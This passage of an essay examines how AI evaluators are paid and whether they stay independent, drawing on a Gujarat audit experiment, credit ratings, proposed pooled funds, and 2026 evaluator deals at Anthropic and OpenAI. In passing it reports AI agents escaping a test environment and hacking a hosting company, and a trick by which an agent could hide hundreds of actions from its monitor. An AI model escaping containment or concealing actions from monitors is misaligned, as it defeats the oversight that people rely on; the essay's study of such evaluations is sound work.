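| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants in the reformed scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the legal limit, according to the repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

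In the ordinary scheme, then, about a third of the readings that auditors reported as legal were really over the limit. In the reformed scheme the share was about 8%. (Both figures are net, so they miss any errors that cancelled out.)

The auditors hired by the plants also chose false readings just under the limit. For airborne particles, they put 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found only 19% of readings in that range, and 59% over the limit. They also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just inside the limit was cheaper than measuring, even at plants that met it.

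Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed scheme. This makes it unlikely that the reform simply attracted more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed scheme than at the other plants, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely acted on smaller violations. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its electricity over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in fewer than 10% of cases. Accurate reports changed what plants did when the regulator was likely to act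 on them. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits of the reform at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

Random assignment, payment from a pool, the higher fee and the repeat checks all started together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately. The bonus for accuracy was introduced a year later, and the pollution levels auditors reported then rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. That suggests the bonus helped, but no group had the other reforms without the bonus for comparison.

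The parts probably depend on each other. If a pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses who it is, the plant can look for a lenient one. Without repeat checks, an assigned auditor can take a bribe, and a better-paid one can keep the extra money and still invent the readings. Someone who copied only the pool into AI testing could not expect Gujarat's results.

The experiment also didn't show what happens when tested companies have to fill the pool and can lobby over how it spends their money, because its pool came from funds raised for the study. And two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two AI evaluators may not, so repeat checks would work better on the bank's two leaks than on its tester's rating of "critical".

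Duflo and colleagues add that assignments should last longer than a year when an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's affairs. This probably applies to evaluating AI developers' systems.

### Credit ratings that borrowers pay for

Rating agencies grade how likely a bond or other security is to repay investors, and the seller of the security usually pays for the grade. Kalkar and colleagues describe how, before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on top ratings for securities built from risky home loans and lost money when the housing market collapsed.

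Plenty of people with no fee at stake also failed to foresee the fall in house prices, so a wrong rating in a crisis doesn't prove bias. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite give more direct evidence on the effect of the fees. In one, Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency. The surveillance team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the ratings team, which was closer to the business side, so the agency evidently had the knowledge to produce better ratings. The size of the disagreement between the teams predicted later downgrades.

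Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was larger where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake, as one would expect if *V* affected its judgement. A gap alone could just mean that the investor-paid agency was too harsh. Neither study assigned agencies at random, so their evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat.

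In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required payment up front. Paying up front stops a seller from withholding the fee after a disappointing rating, but the seller can still choose a different agency next time.

### Other people who could pay

Changing who pays changes the direction of the pressure more often than it removes it.

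| Who pays | Who could gain from overstatement | Who could gain from leniency |
|---|---|---|
| The tested company | An evaluator that hopes to sell repairs | The company, and an evaluator that wants to be asked back |
| The customer | A buyer who wants a lower price | A manager who has already recommended the product |
| A philanthropist | A donor whose cause is the danger, and an evaluator that wants the next grant | A donor who owns shares in an AI company |
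| Government | An agency that wants more money or powers | Ministers who want the national AI industry to grow |
| An insurer | The insurer, if it can charge more for a risk that looks larger | Sales staff who want to sign the client |
| A pooled fund | An administrator whose budget grows with the problem | Paying companies, if they have influence over the fund |

The company being tested is the most readily available source of funding for an evaluation, and some new laws let it keep paying its evaluator. From 2028, Illinois will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Because the developers commission these audits, they choose the auditors.

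Customers have the best reason to want an accurate evaluation, because they suffer if the product is bad, but they have trouble sharing the cost. Suppose 1,000 banks use the same AI model and a thorough test costs £1 million. An equal split would cost each bank only £1,000, but no single bank wants to pay £1 million, and each can hope to read the results of a test that others bought. Customers also rarely have the developer's internal information, which some tests need.

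Philanthropy pays for much of the testing that AI companies don't fund. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, call this funding unpredictable and too small to support the field. The blog itbb, in *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, gives the example of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had received about $25 million over the years from one funder, Open Philanthropy. When a few large grants stopped, Redwood lost most of a year's revenue. An evaluator in that position depends on its donor about as much as a small audit firm depends on its biggest client.

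Donors' other interests can also cast doubt on an evaluator that takes no money from AI companies. METR says it accepts no money from those companies or their executives, but David Sacks and other critics still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Donors' interests could bias METR in either direction. A donor with money in Anthropic might want lenient reports on its models, while one who fears AI might welcome alarming reports.

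A government could pay evaluators out of taxes. *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem*, by NTIA, an American agency that advises the president on technology, favoured more federal support for independent auditing and red teaming, including help with computing power, data and access to systems. It also called for the government to be able to run evaluations itself as a backstop. With public money, the evaluator doesn't depend on the developer for income, but Kalkar and colleagues warn that government bodies face political shifts, funding restrictions and limits on salaries. Salary limits matter a great deal when AI companies are hiring the same people.

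Insurance has a better record than one might expect. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 local entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into TÜV, which now inspects many things, including cars and medical devices. An insurer that must pay for an explosion loses money if its inspector is lenient. It might like an inspector who exaggerates risks, but a competitor with a more accurate inspector could offer a lower premium.

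Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will give discounts to AI companies that pass credible tests. They concede that this is harder for AI than for cars, because one AI failure could affect the whole world at once, and that the approach needs laws that make clear who is liable. Insurers also have no financial reason to care about damage above a policy's limit. If a policy pays out at most £50 million, an accident that does £5 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does £50 million.

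Their main proposal is for the leading AI companies to pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its investment in developing general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at about $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund and take advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would change companies after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

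This plan's weakness is that it is voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, to start the fund and provide the first money. A company that disliked the results of its assessment could stop paying. If five companies each gave $20 million, losing one would cut the fund's income by a fifth, and that risk could influence its managers' choice of the next assessor.

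### A fund that companies must pay into

Kalkar and colleagues try to solve this by making payment compulsory. They have worked out a more detailed design than most, in which an AI company pays for its evaluation but has almost no say in it:

1. Lawmakers set the criteria for which AI systems need an independent evaluation, and oblige companies to pay in advance. Fees depend on the expected work, with a sliding scale so that small firms pay less.
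2. An oversight body decides which organisations qualify as IVOs.
3. A fund administrator collects the money. It sits within the oversight body but has its own governance, in which neither IVOs nor AI companies take part. A publicly accountable body approves its budget and fees.
4. The administrator divides the money into five accounts, for evaluations, a protected reserve, shared methods and new evaluators, public reporting, and running costs. The reserve pays for repeat tests and investigations of incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto its use.
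5. IVOs that want a particular job submit a plan for it. A committee whose members serve fixed terms first checks skill, staffing and security, then compares prices among the plans that are good enough. If several IVOs qualify, they take turns or compete.
6. The company can object to the chosen IVO by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. It can't choose a replacement.
7. The administrator pays in stages, such as when the IVO finishes collecting data and when it delivers its final assessment. The IVO earns no more for a favourable result, and no more for finding extra failures.

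The last rule deals with both biases. The fifth step also prevents a problem Gujarat had, where an auditor could underbid competitors by not doing the work.

None of the precedents that Kalkar and colleagues draw on does everything the fund would have to do:

| Precedent | Who pays | What the payer can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| US audit overseer (PCAOB) | Listed companies and brokers, by law | Which firm audits it |
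| Reviews by a "skilled person" for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority | The financial firm under review | Sometimes, who the reviewer is |
| US drug approval since 1992 | Drug companies, by law | How to run the trials that the regulator reviews |
| Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about removed posts | Meta, through a trust that began with $130 million | Whether to add more money |
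| International Accord on safety in clothing factories | Clothing brands, on a sliding scale | Whether to sign |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and vehicle makers | Little, since independent committees judge the research |

The PCAOB shows that a law can make thousands of companies pay for an overseer, but the PCAOB oversees auditors, and each company still hires its own auditor. When Duflo and colleagues published their results in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly in every market they knew of. The evidence for taking that choice away from the audited party therefore comes mostly from their experiment in Gujarat, and Kalkar and colleagues depart from its design in two ways.

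Their committee would match evaluators to jobs by expertise, while the Gujarat researchers made assignments at random. Some matching is unavoidable because each IVO would qualify only for particular kinds of work, but it also gives evaluators a reason to please the committee. An IVO might expect more work after an alarming report if the committee's members worry a lot about AI, or after a mild one if they admire the industry. The committee could reduce this incentive by choosing at random among the IVOs qualified for each job.

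The protected reserve would pay for repeat tests when there was a documented reason. But an auditor who reports a plausible figure just under the limit gives no reason for suspicion, and the engineers in Gujarat repeated one reading in five whether or not anyone was suspicious. The oversight body would review some evaluations at random, but an evaluator can pass a review of its evidence more easily than a second test. If the reserve paid to repeat 20% of evaluations at random, an evaluation in which an IVO hid a flaw would have a 20% chance of being repeated. That chance could be near zero if the reserve waited for a complaint.

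A compulsory fund also needs a legislature to create it, and AI companies can lobby over the fees and which systems are tested. At first, a few leading developers would provide most of the money. Kalkar and colleagues have an interest too, because some of them work for an evaluation company that might bid for the fund's contracts.

### Anthropic and Accenture

No such fund existed on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to let outsiders work inside the company. Six days later Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work, which includes red teaming models and testing their safeguards. Accenture had completed its purchase of Faculty in March.

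Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluation. This figure is a forecast of each company's spending in the area, though it is often reported as the value of the deal, and Accenture's fee can't be worked out from it. Anthropic's share alone would average at least $200 million a year, which is at least four times the largest yearly contribution Koivula and Tlaie suggested for their fund.

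Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency" of the work. In the long term it wants the money to come from "pooled or government sources", a position it set out in its Advanced AI Framework in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Until such a system exists, it plans to use different arrangements with different evaluators. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* adds that METR and others may try parts of the work with their own funding. Anthropic also said Accenture's experience of how businesses use AI would help it evaluate models. The agreement isn't exclusive, so Anthropic can appoint other evaluators and Accenture can do the same work for other developers.

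These reasons explain why Anthropic didn't wait for a fund, but they explain less well why it chose a company with which it already did so much business. In an earlier collaboration with Amazon's cloud division, Accenture agreed to train over 1,400 engineers as specialists in Anthropic's models, according to Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which helps other companies adopt Claude. Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude.

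Accenture is also a large customer of Anthropic. Tens of thousands of its developers were to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in what the announcement called "our largest ever deployment", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI*. TechCrunch's *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership* reports that the commercial agreement runs for three years and that the companies didn't disclose its financial terms. The agreement should therefore come up for renewal around the end of 2028, in the middle of the five years of planned investment in evaluation.

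Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's evaluation fees. Its revenue was $18.72 billion in the three months to May 2026, according to ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026). Even if all of Anthropic's $200 million a year went to Accenture, it would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue, far below the 10% or 15% at which accountants start to worry.

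But *V* also includes the profit Accenture makes by helping other companies use Claude. If that profit were $100 million a year, and a damaging report made the partnership one percentage point less likely to continue, leniency would be worth $1 million a year to Accenture. A report that frightened Claude's customers could cost Accenture more than that, even if Anthropic took no offence. Faculty's testers work for managers who will think about this, even if the testers never do.

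Accenture also has reasons not to favor Anthropic. It uses Claude Code heavily, so it has reason to want the tool's faults found and fixed. As a consultancy that advises companies on using AI safely, it can also gain if the risks look large but manageable with expert help. And it has no special loyalty to one developer. It announced a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). If Accenture later evaluates OpenAI too, it will have the same conflict of interest.

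On the day of the announcement, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and other researchers signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times, the letter sets conditions on ownership and commercial business, and rules out any payment or reward that depends on what the evaluator finds.

Anthropic doesn't own or govern Accenture, and nothing in the announcement links Accenture's pay to its findings. But Accenture doesn't seem to meet the condition on commercial business. It could be argued that the Claude business isn't "significant" for a consultancy with revenue of around $75 billion a year, but the two companies thought it important enough to create a joint business group, and it was a record for Anthropic.

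The letter's conditions don't rule out direct payment by the developer, so Anthropic's stated preference is stricter on that point than the researchers' minimum. Anthropic could act on that preference without waiting for a law. For example, it could put five years of evaluation money into an irrevocable trust, like the one Meta set up for its Oversight Board, and let the trustees choose the evaluators. Accenture might still win the work, but Anthropic would no longer decide whether to renew its contract.

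OpenAI also chose its first embedded evaluators itself. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought all four were good choices. None has a consulting business comparable to Accenture's. METR refuses company money, which removes evaluation fees from *V*, but OpenAI still decides whether METR comes back.

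## How an unpaid evaluator can still depend on the company it tests

Evaluators that refuse company money, as METR does, still depend on AI companies for access. Suppose a non-profit expects its work inside one AI company to attract £1 million in donations over the next few years. A harsh report that lowers its chance of being invited back by 10 percentage points would then cost it £100,000 in expected donations. Its researchers may also want to keep seeing the most advanced models before almost anyone else.

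### What a company can give and take away

Anyone can buy access to a model that is on sale, but only the developer can give an evaluator access to an unreleased model or to records of what it has done inside the company. For now, the developer can usually refuse. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

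AI companies also give evaluators free computing credits, which pay for running the companies' models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats an evaluator as controlling a philanthropic grant while it lasts, but as only partly controlling credits that a provider can withdraw. In the twelve African evaluation projects and three international joint tests the paper covers, evaluators who designed a test without controlling the computing, data or model access never had more than partial independence. That result follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which requires an evaluator to be able to repeat its tests without risking its access.

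METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. It could use that money to replace at least some of its credits, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer won't give it access.

Too little time can limit an evaluator as much as too little access. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher investigated. They initially had two days at OpenAI's offices, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If all three had read records for eight hours on each of the six days, at ten minutes per record, they would have read 864 records.

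The researchers left much of the reading to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". A short deadline usually makes an evaluation more lenient, because evaluators can't report problems they had no time to find, but mistakes by the AI agents could also cause false alarms.

Confidentiality rules protect trade secrets, but they can also hide that a test took place. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers doing the work know which developer is involved, and they use a codename. If a company stopped such a test halfway, outsiders might never learn that it had begun.

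A company's right to edit the published report matters even more. In July and August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. They found a trick that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

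Other agreements that year gave evaluators more freedom. The table's other sources include UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, writing by Zvi Mowshowitz, and uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reprints METR's own summary in German.

| Assessment in 2026 | What the company could remove | What the evaluator could say about removals |
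|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, July–August | Sensitive information | Nothing |
| METR on the speed of Anthropic's research, August–October | Anything not already public | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether the conclusions depended on it |
| METR as embedded evaluator at Anthropic, from October | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design | What kind of material it was, and whether METR agreed |
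| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | How the removals affect the conclusions |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four AI companies, stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. The summary about OpenAI's monitoring gave readers no such assurance.

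Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. SecureBio works under tighter terms with Anthropic and needs permission to publish its results, according to UA.News. That requirement is in tension with SecureBio's own rule that developers may not hide unfavourable findings.

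An evaluator may also hope the company will hire or buy it. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded evaluators, for more than $5 billion, according to a report that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire turned the offer down, which suggests its founders weren't desperate to please OpenAI. But OpenAI could make another offer, and a damaging evaluation from Goodfire might make that less likely.

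Friendship can bias an evaluator who has nothing to gain. A tester who shares a house with someone on the company's safety team may find it hard to write that the team was careless. Bias from shared beliefs is harder to notice. If the evaluator and the developer both think that losing control of AI is the main danger, they may overstate that danger and neglect others, such as careless handling of customers' data.

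### The charges against METR

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei named METR as an example of the outsiders he wanted inside AI companies. Two days later the writer Kevin Bass accused METR of depending on Anthropic's share price, in a post that drew nearly five million views.

Bass (2026) argued that METR depends on Anthropic through Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested in Anthropic. He said that Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares worth more than $7.7 billion into a foundation, Good Ventures, which was the main funder of the organisations around METR. Bass concluded that METR couldn't afford to harm Anthropic and was "on Anthropic's payroll". He also said the same money paid for journalism that spreads fear of AI, which created demand for evaluators.

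Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* notes that Forbes had reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, donated Anthropic shares to a non-profit vehicle. Forbes put the holding at no more than 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% is worth $7.7 billion, so Bass seems to have used the highest possible figure. Moskovitz confirmed that the shares are in "our foundation" and said he gets no personal benefit from them. The Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI, acknowledges that most of its funding as of 2025 came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker closely linked to Good Ventures. Tarbell says donors don't control its reporting.

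The evidence is weakest for the link between the foundation and METR. METR names more than a dozen supporters, including the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is on the list, but either could still have contributed, because the list ends with "many others" and includes funds that pool money from several donors. Protos did not verify Bass's account.

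Even if METR receives some of this money, Anthropic's share price could have very little effect on METR's budget. Suppose the foundation holds $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares, gives away 5% of their value each year and sends 1% of those gifts to METR. A report that cut Anthropic's value by 1% would then cost METR $38,500 a year. If the foundation took offence at the report and stopped giving, METR would lose $3.85 million a year.

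METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, and its written policy bars donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading ones. METR also promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it can't remove. It is therefore wrong to say that METR is on the companies' payroll. But the ban on donations covers employees, and Moskovitz is a shareholder. According to Protos, METR's policy is that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders", which sets no limit on money from people who own part of a company under test.

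Critics also pointed out that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving. The marriage is public record, but it would bear on METR's work only if Coefficient Giving or its leaders were important donors to METR. One commenter quoted by Protos included that condition when making the accusation.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and praises its candour, but argues that under accountants' rules METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. That may be true, but in a field with a few hundred experts the same rules would exclude many possible replacements.

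Gyges also makes an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Gyges is right on this point, and changing METR's donors wouldn't help.

METR also has an older connection to the policies it now helps to assess. It developed an early version of the idea that companies should strengthen their safeguards as their models become more capable, and many AI developers then adopted policies based on it. Accountants would call this a self-review threat, because METR's researchers could be slow to conclude that the whole approach is inadequate, even while criticising how one company applies it.

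### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR's reports show no obvious sign that it is protecting Anthropic. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research.

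Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR wrote an updated review. METR (2026) published both versions with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see how its opinion changed after it talked to the company. Few evaluators in the earlier cases offered anything similar.

METR published its most prominent reports on Anthropic on 5 November. For one, its staff spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing researchers. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times, and that AI itself had probably caused most of the increase. The same day, METR published a review of Anthropic's August risk report and said the risk report had understated this acceleration.

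Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, and it added a table showing which evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

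McCandlish's reason is plausible, but it also suits Anthropic, and outsiders can't judge how much of the removed material would have helped a competitor. The work took place under older terms than those of METR's embedded role, and it is unclear whether the newer, narrower terms would have kept more of the evidence in the report.

These reports are good evidence that METR will contradict Anthropic in public while it still wants access, but weaker evidence that METR's judgement is free from bias. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions about speed. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and some investors would be pleased to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. The criticism of the August risk report is stronger evidence of unbiased judgement, because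 it is hard to see how Anthropic gained from it.

Bass's theory is hard to test because a mild report would show METR protecting Anthropic, while an alarming one would show it spreading the fear that helps Anthropic. As with the security claims Herley calls unfalsifiable, Bass would need to say in advance what METR could publish that would count against him. A fairer test would give the same unredacted evidence to a second team with different donors and friends, then compare the two teams' conclusions.

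### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also depend on what a company's employees are willing to tell them. Around the start of October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissal to their contacts with outside evaluators.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as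 an accusation that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied.

Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI said that all three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Its research leaders said the researchers' public letter had left out a "significant breach of trust", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The leaders denied that anyone had lost a job for raising concerns, and repeated OpenAI's promise to bring in outside assessors. In the letter,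 published a day before the leaders' statement, the researchers said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. METR declined to comment.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation. An employer may have good legal reasons to keep such evidence private. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, employees who don't know what contact is allowed may avoid evaluators altogether. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

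A small change in employees' willingness to talk can greatly change an evaluator's chance of learning about a flaw. Suppose 40 employees know about a flaw, and each has an independent 5% chance of mentioning it to the evaluator. The evaluator then has an 87% chance of hearing about it. If fear lowers each employee's chance to 1%, the evaluator's chance falls to 33%. If each employee's chance stays at 5% but the evaluator may speak to only five of them, it falls to 23%.

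The agreements that OpenAI signed in November include restrictions of this second kind. Apollo's team may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also complained that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

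### Terms that would protect an embedded evaluator

Anthropic says it would prefer pooled or government funding to paying Accenture directly. Even with that funding, the company being tested would still decide whether to let evaluators in. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* therefore focuses on the terms of the visit, which it says the company and the evaluator should agree on before work begins.

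Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer would have to explain each refusal. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could read each report before publication and remove sensitive information within narrow limits, but evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether the removals affected their conclusions. Serious problems that the developer left unresolved would go to its board or another oversight body.

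These terms would have prevented the summary on OpenAI's monitoring from omitting any mention of redactions. They might not have helped readers of METR's November report, because METR already had the right to say that important evidence was missing. If a developer can't safely publish the evidence, readers need another evaluator to look at it.

The paper suggests a cooling-off period before departing evaluators take certain jobs, mainly because companies worry that evaluators will take trade secrets to a competitor. If the period also covered jobs at the tested company, it would reduce but not remove the temptation to please a future employer. Suppose an evaluator could earn an extra £200,000 a year for the next five years by moving to the company. A one-year wait would cost the evaluator £200,000 but still leave £800,000 to gain. A five-year wait would remove the whole gain, but few good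 engineers would accept one.

Rotation, or replacing evaluators after a set time, limits how close they can become to the company's staff. A team that needs three months to learn the company's systems spends a quarter of its time doing so if it is replaced every year, and about 8% if it is replaced every three years. Replacing a third of the team each year would keep some people who know the systems, but they could pass on their friendships and habits of thought to new members.

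Legal protection would limit a company's power to punish an evaluator. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe AI models risk losing access or facing legal threats, and that others have called for a "safe harbour" for evaluators. A safe harbour must still let the company act against someone who leaks secrets, and the two sides may disagree about whether a leak occurred. It also wouldn't protect employees unless it covered them too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that companies appoint a liaison to save time for everyone, which is close to the job Korbak was doing when OpenAI dismissed him.

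All this takes work from a company's safety staff as well as from evaluators, and may delay other projects. Companies also risk lawsuits and bad publicity if evaluators find misconduct. A developer that must accept all these terms at once may decide not to invite evaluators unless the law requires it to.

Some critics would prefer no evaluation to a weak one, because the evaluator's reputation makes the company look safer than anyone has shown it to be. Gyges thinks presenting METR as a check on Anthropic looks like an attempt to evade real oversight. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, made a similar complaint about evaluators who describe their work for OpenAI as "collaborations".

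Suppose there is a 30% chance that a company has a serious flaw, and the flaw is equally likely to be in any of three departments. Evaluators are allowed to examine only one department, where they would certainly find the flaw if it were there. If they find nothing, the chance that the company has a flaw falls only to about 22%. A reader who sees "independent evaluators found no serious flaw" may assume that the chance is close to zero.

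But weak evaluations have also found things that companies had missed. OpenAI said it patched the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found in its live monitoring system, although neither group has checked the repairs. Refusing to take part would have left those weaknesses in place. Evaluators can reduce the false comfort such evaluations can give by stating in the first paragraph of the report what they were not allowed to examine, and by reserving the right to announce that they have withdrawn.

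## How regulators and buyers judge whether an evaluator is independent

In 2026, Illinois, California and Connecticut passed laws on who may evaluate AI systems, and each had to decide what makes an evaluator independent. Most of the new rules cover whether the evaluator has a financial stake in the company or is paid for a particular result. They contain much less about evaluators that hope to sell the company something afterwards, which was the problem with the bank's tester.

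### Three states, four laws

Illinois is the only US state that requires large AI developers to hire an outside auditor, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The rule covers companies that train the most powerful models and have revenue above $500 million a year. It starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a plan for managing catastrophic risks, followed it and met the law's other requirements, but doesn't have to attack the models itself.

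The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has "a financial interest in the other party". It also forbids tying the auditor's pay to the results. The Act doesn't define a financial interest. The ban would clearly cover an auditor that owned shares in the developer, but it is less clear whether it covers one that earns money by installing the developer's models for other companies, as Accenture does with Anthropic's. A court could treat that business as a financial interest, or decide that the phrase only means ownership.

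The developer applies this test first, because it chooses the auditor and breaks the law if it chooses wrongly. The auditor's report must list any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days, so competitors and journalists can look for ties the report left out. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the software reseller Carahsoft. For the smallest company that has to commission an audit, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

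Illinois also wants auditors to recommend improvements when they find that a developer has departed from the rules. The audit rules do not expressly ban auditors from selling those improvements to the developer afterwards.

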